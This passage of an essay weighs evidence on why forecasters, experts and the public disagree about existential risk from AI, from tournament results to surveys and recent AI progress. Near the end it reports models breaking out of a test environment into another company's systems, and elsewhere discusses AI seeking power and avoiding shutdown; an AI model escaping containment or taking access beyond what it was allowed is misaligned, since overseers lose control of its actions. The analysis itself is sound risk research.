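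The second finding is good evidence that believers misjudged their opponents. The first is harder to interpret because it could have either of two explanations. People looking for confirmation might make extreme claims only where nobody can check them, but people who think AI will become dangerous only after it overtakes humans would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for later. The lack of movement in the two sides' views doesn't prove that anyone was irrational, since each side may have had reason to distrust the other.

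People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the format in which they answer. In a public survey connected with the tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds (such as 1 in 1,000) than in percentages. A staff member of the institute thought the format would affect tournament participants less, since most specialists already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the exact size of a figure such as 0.38% is still uncertain.

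### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and much more discussion, in an adversarial collaboration, where opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025) presents the study in the journal *Risk Analysis*, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it at length.

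Eleven "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two specialists, had put the chance of extinction caused by AI below 1% in the tournament. The institute expected the eleven "concerned" participants, AI safety researchers and generalists knowledgeable about AI, to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. Sceptics read a recommended series of essays on AI risk, and both sides debated in an online forum. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other camp, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

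In this study, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over the study, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

The other side's arguments explain little of even this small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited the growing response from governments and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. Only one mentioned a historical point about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typo.

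| AI outcome | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Severe harm in the last row includes extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in how people rate their own lives. The two camps nearly agreed on that row. Both also gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important thinking tasks. They differed over how quickly the consequences would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

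This resembles the pattern in the Good Judgment ratings. The sceptics accepted some of the most startling claims about the technology but doubted that it would end human civilisation soon. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the camps disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every domain, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* likewise reports that sceptics saw the world as more resilient.

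### Looking for evidence that would settle it

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and tested 33 as short forecasting questions. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group that tests AI for dangerous abilities would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

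The answer to this question would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Sceptics said that a demonstration would move them more than theory had, and concerned participants said that years of progress without such abilities would reassure them. The two sides' other cruxes mostly differed. Concerned participants wanted to know how AI safety research would go, while sceptics wanted to know about new lethal technologies and about AI systems seeking power in harmful ways.

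Each crux could have a small effect even if sceptics were open to changing their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later put it at 1% or more. A 20% chance, for example, would require her present estimate to be at least 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.2%. A result could still raise her estimate a great deal, but she has to think that result unlikely.

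### Steps, base rates and the burden of proof

At the end, the organisers asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. At least five sceptics cited the number of steps that would have to go wrong. One of them, using the alias Flint, wrote that a failure at any step would make extinction "highly improbable". This is the clearest evidence from any of these projects that people consciously discount the AI argument for its length, although people's stated reasons aren't always their real ones. Flint's argument assumes that there are no other routes to extinction, which Yudkowsky would dispute.

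The sceptics also had doubts unrelated to the argument's length. They thought that theory deserved little weight without real examples, and that killing every human would be very hard. One complained that the concerned camp spent too much time "in silos that lack ideological diversity", which is a worry about argument selection. A concerned participant summarising the sceptics' views wrote that, as a class, long arguments built on vague concepts such as "intelligence" are often wrong. Carlsmith had the same worry about detailed visions of the future.

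Concerned participants replied that survival also has many requirements, as Soares had argued. One wrote, "Non-extinction looks conjunctive." If both outcomes require many things to happen, counting steps can't support one camp over the other. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the study noticed that the sceptics' published summaries of the other side's best arguments omit this point.

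Both camps used base rates, or frequencies in similar past cases, but chose different cases. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived earlier technologies. Concerned participants started from the arrival of a more intelligent species, humans, who helped drive large mammals extinct on most continents. Neither comparison needs a long argument. One superforecaster who commented on the study considered the historical analogy weak, but said that the bare thought of creating agents more powerful than people moved him far more than anything more complicated.

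Another commenter on the announcement suggested that the concerned camp relies on long arguments because it has the burden of proof. Nobody has built AGI, no technology has wiped out humanity, and no supply chain has run without people. A sceptic can point to this record without describing any particular future. Someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, which usually takes several steps.

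The superforecaster replied that this may be why the arguments are long, but it doesn't make them more reliable. He thought that long, complex arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if one fails to persuade careful people with good track records, that is a strong sign it isn't an exception.

A burden of proof amounts to a low prior probability. The historical record can justify a low prior, although, as with the accelerator safety analysis, only survivors can observe that record. A sceptic who has used the record to set her prior shouldn't count it again against every premise.

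Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics doubted that such arguments help in forecasting. They see this as part of a wider difference in worldview. A commenter objected that nobody knows whether the concerned camp trusts long arguments on other subjects. Trusting them only about AI would look like special pleading, whereas trusting them in general may be mistaken but is at least consistent. Sceptics could fairly be asked whether they trust long arguments for conclusions they like.

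### Did they engage, and who were they?

Many readers thought that the tournament was too shallow a test. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments for AI extinction and had too little time to absorb them among a dozen other questions. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time their memory of the details had faded. Another doubted that people could properly discuss such complicated subjects in comment threads and had wanted calls. About half of the specialists (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

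Participants in the adversarial collaboration had dozens of hours, moderated calls and sessions with outside AI risk experts, and could mostly summarise the other side well. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" that poor engagement wasn't the main cause of disagreement. "Moderate" seems right, because someone can repeat an argument accurately without having seen why it persuades others, and three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group.

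In the second study, the organisers chose sceptics who had already given very low estimates, so their failure to move is weaker evidence about superforecasters in general. The first study largely avoided this problem. One of the two specialists among the sceptics replied that the result is still informative, because they could have found flaws in their early thinking and raised their estimates by a few points. The superforecaster added that the tournament's broader group hadn't moved either, and inferred that less sceptical forecasters probably wouldn't have moved in the longer study either. This is a reasonable guess, but it combines evidence from a group that discussed AI briefly with evidence from a group that the organisers had selected for disagreeing.

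Selection also affected the other camp. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the collaboration, recommended many of the concerned participants. In the tournament, about 42% of specialists had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. A commenter also suggested that specialists willing to spend months arguing about the end of the world may be unusually open to strange ideas. The gap between specialists and superforecasters therefore partly reflects different social circles and perhaps different temperaments.

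The participants seem to have known how much their peers influenced them. For both camps, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because a change of mind among trusted people would signal important new evidence than because participants would simply want to conform. Relying on peers this way is sensible if the peers examine the evidence themselves, but if they all wait for one another, a whole camp can keep its view for years, whether or not it is right.

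## What recorded debates and opinion surveys show

The forecasters and reviewers who rated Carlsmith's argument judged premises he had chosen and worded. In conversation, people choose their own premises and leave many unsaid. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the premises from interviews about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, where researchers, executives and critics often talk for two or three hours.

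### Counting premises in podcast interviews

The interviews run from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared the two summaries with the transcript and merged them. The models then used the summaries to list each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. They labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a value judgment or a definition, and added unstated premises that the conclusions seemed to need. This gave Koçak and colleagues 1,943 conclusions about AI risk.

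To check the results, two doctoral students extracted arguments from 30 of the summaries themselves and then reviewed what the models had found. In November 2025, one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of the models' 109 arguments, and said that the models had missed others. When they reviewed a new version in June 2026, both accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation and found nothing invented. This is good evidence that the arguments match the summaries, though the students didn't compare them with the interviews. But the models found almost twice as many arguments in the same 30 summaries the second time, so the number of arguments, and perhaps of premises, depends partly on how finely the models divide what a guest said.

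Pessimistic conclusions had 5.85 premises on average, optimistic ones 5.47 and neutral ones 5.33. These averages cover all the AI topics in the interviews, including jobs and relationships as well as existential risk. The difference remained when Koçak and colleagues controlled for topic, date, and the speaker's profession and gender. They suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue at greater length, which would fit the idea that the burden of proof is on pessimists.

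However, the difference is far too small to explain the gap in belief. Suppose a listener gives every premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are. For arguments of average length, she would give the pessimist's premises a 27.1% chance of all being true (0.8^5.85) and the optimist's a 29.5% chance (0.8^5.47). The extra 0.38 of a premise lowers her credence by about 8%. If she gave each premise only a 50% chance, the reduction would still be only 23%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the two camps' median estimates of existential catastrophe were 20% and 0.12%, a 167-fold difference. For 0.38 of a premise to make that much difference, each premise would need a probability of about 1 in 700,000.

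Counting premises also ignores how they fit together. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued on the podcast that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable, and the models found 15 premises in his argument. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy needed only eight to argue that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligent AI. According to the models, Yampolskiy's premises form a single argument, whereas LeCun reaches his conclusion by three parallel routes. Suppose, to keep things simple, that each of LeCun's routes has five independent premises, all 80% likely. If any one route is enough, the chance that at least one has only true premises is

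1 − (1 − 0.8⁵)³ = 70%.

If he needs all 15 premises, the chance is 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%, a twentieth of the other figure. It isn't obvious which figure is fairer. His conclusion covers rogue superintelligence, bioweapons and persuasion by AI, and his premises cover these dangers in turn, so a critic could say he has to establish all three.

For 76% of the conclusions, the models also had to supply at least one premise that the speaker hadn't stated. Speakers left out about a third of their causal claims and more than 40% of their value judgments. A podcast listener therefore usually hears a shorter argument than the one in the data, and if she doubts it, she may be reacting to a missing premise that she can't identify.

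### Where the speakers disagree

Koçak and colleagues then had the models compare every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, making 9,182 pairs. In 82% of the pairs, one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. For those pairs, the models looked for premises that contradicted each other and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled another disagreement.

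| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers talked most about facts but disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. LeCun and Yampolskiy both think human extinction would be unacceptable, and the models identified three root disagreements between the two men: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AI systems could contain rogue ones, and whether past success with countermeasures is evidence about a disaster that allows no second chance. Four other disagreements, such as whether better systems are automatically safer, depend on how gradual progress will be, so someone who changed their mind about the pace of progress could change their mind about several premises at once.

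The pattern suggests that the speakers doubt particular claims, as the superforecasters did, and aren't just reacting to the argument's length. But this result was likely because the method is designed to identify pairs of contradictory premises. Someone who thinks long speculative arguments are usually wrong need not contradict any single premise. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good grounds for a belief.

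In an interview, the investor Marc Andreessen argued that claims of existential risk from AI offer no testable hypotheses, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. This is a reason to discount the whole argument, but the models recorded it as one fact and one value judgment among others. People may also have reasons they don't give in an interview, and Koçak and colleagues say they analysed only what speakers expressed.

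### Unfamiliarity and doubt among AI experts

If people discount the AI argument because it is unfamiliar, those who know it best should doubt it least. Field (2025) examined this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. He e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field had found through a safety fellowship he also took part in.

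Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, and it is close to the starting point of Carlsmith's argument. Only 21% said they knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name, which refers to the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values. Only 2% were that unfamiliar with logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

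Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The contrast was sharper on some other questions. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

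Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. His data also fit the reverse explanation, since people who worry about AI catastrophe have more reason to read about it, and some make it their career. The safety researchers in his sample rated the claim that people overstate the risks 1.57 out of 5 on average, which implies about 3.3 for everyone else. If they also scored two points higher on familiarity, on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.3, the difference between this small group and the others would produce a correlation of about −0.19, even if familiarity made no difference within either group. The two points and the 1.3 are assumptions, but they show how easily a few safety researchers could account for most of the result.

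A third possibility is that people who find the argument unconvincing stop reading early, as in Trammell's filter. Their doubt would then explain why they don't know the later literature, and a one-time survey can't distinguish this from doubt caused by unfamiliarity. Researchers could help separate the two by surveying experts before they encounter the argument, randomly assigning some of them to a thorough course on it, and surveying everyone again months later.

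Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The two views are compatible, and if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

### What a reading or a talk changes

Field did run a small randomised test. Each expert read one of four passages, chosen at random:

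- an excerpt on alignment by Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who wrote a leading textbook
- Bill Joy's warning about the dangers of several technologies
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of rapid AI progress in the near future
- a *WIRED* news article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which didn't mention AGI or existential risk and served as the comparison

Agreement that researchers should be concerned rose slightly, but no passage had a statistically significant effect. Readers rated Russell's the most convincing.

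Only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, a simple comparison of final answers has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one point on a five-point scale. Asking people before and after the reading, as Field did, makes smaller differences somewhat easier to detect. The result makes it unlikely that a single passage transforms expert opinion, but the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Because the passages differed in author, content and style, even a clear difference wouldn't have shown which feature mattered.

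Larger changes followed a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the case for extinction, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming companies could develop the technology largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

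| Had previously heard or read about such arguments | People | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| At expert level | 10 | −4 |

It is reasonable for newcomers to change their views the most, since the others had already taken most of the arguments into account. But newcomers are also least able to tell whether a convincing argument is a good one, as Alexander found with ancient history. The fall among experts means little, because only two of the ten changed their answers.

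Newcomers had also started at about the same level as everyone else, so unfamiliarity didn't go with doubt in this audience. But these people had chosen to hear a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The survey is also weak evidence about the talk's effect, because it had no comparison group or later follow-up, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author. Even in an anonymous survey, people who have just listened to someone for an hour may give the answers they think he wants.

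*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a survey experiment with better controls. Participants state their views before and after reading one of five packets of texts. Four packets describe one of two types of AI system in either human-like or neutral language, and the fifth, called "Doomsday", contains articles about severe, large-scale risks. The researchers added the fifth to check that one reading session could measurably change opinions. This design can detect whether alarming articles change opinions, but not whether people would respond differently to a shorter case or a more trusted writer.

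None of these tests compared short and long versions of the same argument, or attributed the same text to different speakers. Laboratory studies have varied the speaker for claims about cough remedies and energy drinks, but people have less reason to suspect a whole profession or industry on those topics.

### What experts now expect

The most recent expert estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical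 tasks.

| Catastrophe happens by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The assumption about capabilities, which resembles Carlsmith's first premise, changes the estimates for 2050 and 2100 by a factor of five. Yet even if AI matches the best humans by 2030, the median expert still puts the chance of a catastrophe this large at 10%. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before so many people died, a doubt about escalation similar to the superforecasters' doubt about Carlsmith's fifth premise.

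LEAP also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. So superforecasters don't dismiss AI dangers in general, even though they were much less worried than specialists about catastrophe in the 2022 tournament.

Survey estimates of catastrophic AI risk depend heavily on how "catastrophic" is defined. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance each of "catastrophic" outcomes within five years. LEAP's experts were evidently judging a different kind of event, since they gave only a 1% chance to the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2030, even with rapid progress.

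In the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the question that Kestin and Soares later adapted, about human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, researchers were randomly given one of three similar questions, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. One odd wording is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, although people who worry about AI may have been more willing to respond.

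### Does the public discount the conclusion?

In a September 2026 poll of Americans, 73% said they were concerned "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes another poll from that month, in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

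Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten human survival. That is fair if "a risk" means any probability worth worrying about, but the poll doesn't show how high people think the probability is. Someone who puts it at 1% can reasonably be very concerned, for the reasons Price gives, and so can someone who puts it at 50%. The 73% is therefore compatible with people heavily discounting the arguments for that risk.

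Before the event, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but only 57% put the probability of catastrophe at 40% or more. At least 36% of the audience therefore called reducing the risk a priority while putting the probability of catastrophe below 40%.

When asked for a probability, the median American in an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15%, although the most common answer was around 1%. That median is about three times both Carlsmith's 5% for 2070 and the 5% that researchers gave in 2023. But such estimates depend heavily on whether people answer in odds or percentages, so the 15% figure isn't good evidence of a settled belief.

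These surveys ask about the conclusion without presenting an argument for it, so even a reliable figure wouldn't measure a discount. Most respondents have probably never considered anything like Carlsmith's six premises, and may be thinking of films, news reports or their own experience with chatbots. Many also seem to have a different danger in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so, which is the danger Carlsmith's argument is about. To find out whether the public discounts that argument, a pollster would have to ask people how likely they thought the conclusion was before and after they heard the argument, and how likely they thought each premise was.

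The public's lower estimate for the smaller harm event suggests that the public isn't more alarmed than experts about everything. Forecasters saw several ways for such an event to happen, most often through cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. The public may have underestimated the combined chance of these, as people did with the twelve spinners.

Distrust of the AI industry doesn't seem to have made most people dismiss the danger. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% were both distrustful and concerned. People who distrust those leaders may suspect them of building something dangerous.

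Changes in opinion over time are harder to explain by anything in the argument itself. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. General unease about AI hardly changed over the same period. Pew Research Center found that in both 2023 and 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life.

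The case for AI catastrophe has the same number of premises for liberals and conservatives, so its length can't explain why only one group became more worried. Both groups have also had three more years to get used to it, so unfamiliarity could explain the difference only if liberals had heard much more about it. The two groups may instead trust different speakers or follow news that covers AI differently. Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements now based on forecasts and causes could become conflicts of identity and values, which evidence would be less likely to resolve.

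## What later events show about the discount

Some claims about AI that sounded far-fetched in 2022 have since come true, so we can check whether the people who doubted them forecast worse than others. Most of these claims were about what AI systems would be able to do, and hardly any were about whether people would lose control of them.

### Forecasts from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had answers. The organisers scored the forecasts on those questions that September and summarised the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart,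 a difference that could easily be chance. Educated members of the public were much less accurate, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

On AI, both groups gave low probabilities to results that then occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (maths contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams from high school to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% |
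| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were not independent, because faster progress in language models made all of them more likely. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the specialists', which is 65 times higher. If they had been as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would have equalled the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the specialists, less than four times higher. The results favour the specialists in both cases, but they are closer to one large forecasting error than to four separate ones.

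Superforecasters were more accurate than specialists about climate technology because they expected less change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024; the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. Superforecasters also expected less change than specialists in AI, but there it made them less accurate.

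The mix of questions also favoured doubters. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Someone who doubts every dramatic claim will score well on such questions even if she can't tell good arguments from bad ones.

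Superforecasters had underestimated AI before. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of scores on MATH, MMLU and two other benchmarks. He reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that after the first year the true scores were far above what most forecasters had thought likely, and that he and other experts he talked to had also expected lower scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Two misses in the same direction are better evidence of bias than one, because the first result should have informed the second forecast, but this evidence covers only two years of closely related tests.

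### Progress since early 2025

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with earlier forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
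| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

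The superforecasters' revenue forecast was only about half a year too late, while the researchers' date for the maths problem was 28 years too late. Even Todd, who had been more bullish than most, had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. This discount for unfamiliarity was reasonable at the time. He also made the mistake of treating a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as much smaller than a rise from 10% to 20%, although each is a doubling and took about the same amount of progress. He says his forecasts improved once he had corrected both problems.

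Todd's review is also evidence about how far to distrust a speaker with a motive. Company leaders gain from making AI sound impressive, but most of what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Over this period, a listener who ignored their predictions would have done worse than one who added up to a year to their dates.

Forecasters did better in other comparisons. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on FrontierMath and one other benchmark, and fairly close on two more. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low.

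Some believers also expected faster progress than has occurred. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of Carlsmith's more worried reviewers, helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) they estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised the estimate to 75%. Most forecasters had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

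### Carlsmith's premises at the end of 2026

Carlsmith's argument allows until 2070, and so far events bear mainly on its first half.

| Premise | Evidence by December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The systems are possible and affordable. | AI solves famous open problems and carries out long tasks. | Strong support |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | Two companies have more than $100 billion in annualised revenue. | Strong support |
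| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build. | Models under test broke into another company's systems. | Some support |
| 4. Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage. | No such damage has occurred. | Untested |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power. | None | Untested |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe. | None | Mostly a question of values |

Scientific research is on Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring power, and AI now does some kinds of mathematics better than anyone. The first premise also requires AI to understand how power works, which is harder to observe, so a careful reader might not be certain that the premise is true.

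Carlsmith's main doubt about the second premise was that specialised tools, or systems that don't plan, might do most of the work people want. Revenue alone can't settle this because some of it comes from ordinary chatbots. But Todd lists the software that lets models act as agents as one of the four main drivers of progress, which suggests that planning is useful.

The third premise is harder to judge. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* uses the term "warning shots" for cases where fairly weak systems seek power in ways nobody intended, such as by lying to people, breaking out of contained environments or getting unauthorised access to resources. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI describes this as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve cybersecurity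 tests, which it was running with some safeguards switched off. According to Muncaster's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (2026), the company also called the incident a warning shot.

The incident shows that training had not removed this kind of behaviour. But the premise is about whether safe systems are harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy, and Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many problems first. Suppose an incident like this had an 80% chance of happening by now if the premise is true and a 50% chance if it is false. Carlsmith's 40% probability for the premise should then rise to about 52%.

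On the same figures, the absence of any such incident should have lowered his 40% to 21%, because if incidents are evidence of danger, their absence must be some evidence against it. Carlsmith also warns that more capable systems may produce fewer warning shots, since they will be better at predicting what people will detect. If he is right, an incident in a very capable system would be more surprising and its absence less informative.

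The fourth and fifth premises remain untested. The lack of a trillion-dollar disaster so far is very weak evidence against the fourth, since few people expected one by 2026. How companies and governments respond to the Hugging Face incident will be more informative, because one of Carlsmith's reasons for giving the fourth premise only 65% was that it requires people to have responded inadequately to earlier warnings.

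### How far the later premises should move

If a reader now treats the first two premises as certain, Carlsmith's 2021 figures for the other four multiply to 9.9%, up from 5.1% for all six. The superforecasters' medians from May 2023 multiply to 0.3%, up from 0.2%. The same update adds almost five percentage points to Carlsmith's estimate and a tenth of a point to the superforecasters'.

The sceptic's best reply to the forecasting record is that rapid progress hardly contradicts the superforecasters' view, because they had already given the first two premises 80% and 90%. Carlsmith notes in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that their medians even imply a 10% chance that AI systems seeking power will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. They doubted that the damage would grow until humanity lost control, and an AI system winning a maths medal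 is not evidence about that.

The reply is largely right, but it leaves out the speed of progress. A forecaster can be confident that powerful AI will exist by 2070 and still be surprised by how soon it arrives. Carlsmith argues that if very capable agents follow soon after the first serious warning shots, researchers and governments will have less time to respond to those warnings. Faster progress therefore makes the third, fourth and fifth premises somewhat more likely, even for someone who never doubted the first.

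A person's general outlook could also link the premises. A forecaster who underestimated AI because she distrusts theory and expects most things to stay the same may doubt the later premises for the same reason. Soares would say that she should now trust her rivals more on those premises too. If those rivals are the specialists who did better on the tournament's AI questions, their median forecast is a rough limit on how far this argument should move her. That median was 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, compared with the superforecasters' 0.38%.

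Someone who trusted the two groups equally would have started at about 1.7%. Her estimate should rise to about 2.4% if she treats the four AI results as a single test, and to about 3% if she treats them as four independent tests. Even if she deferred completely to the specialists, she would be far less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares. She may have reason to raise her estimate by less than these figures imply, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks.

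Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had also said in advance what would change their minds. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, neither progress in many AI capabilities nor near-term economic effects seemed to be a strong crux. Sceptics who have kept their estimates through two years of surprising test scores are therefore being consistent. For the same reason, they can't claim much support from the lack of a large effect on GDP.

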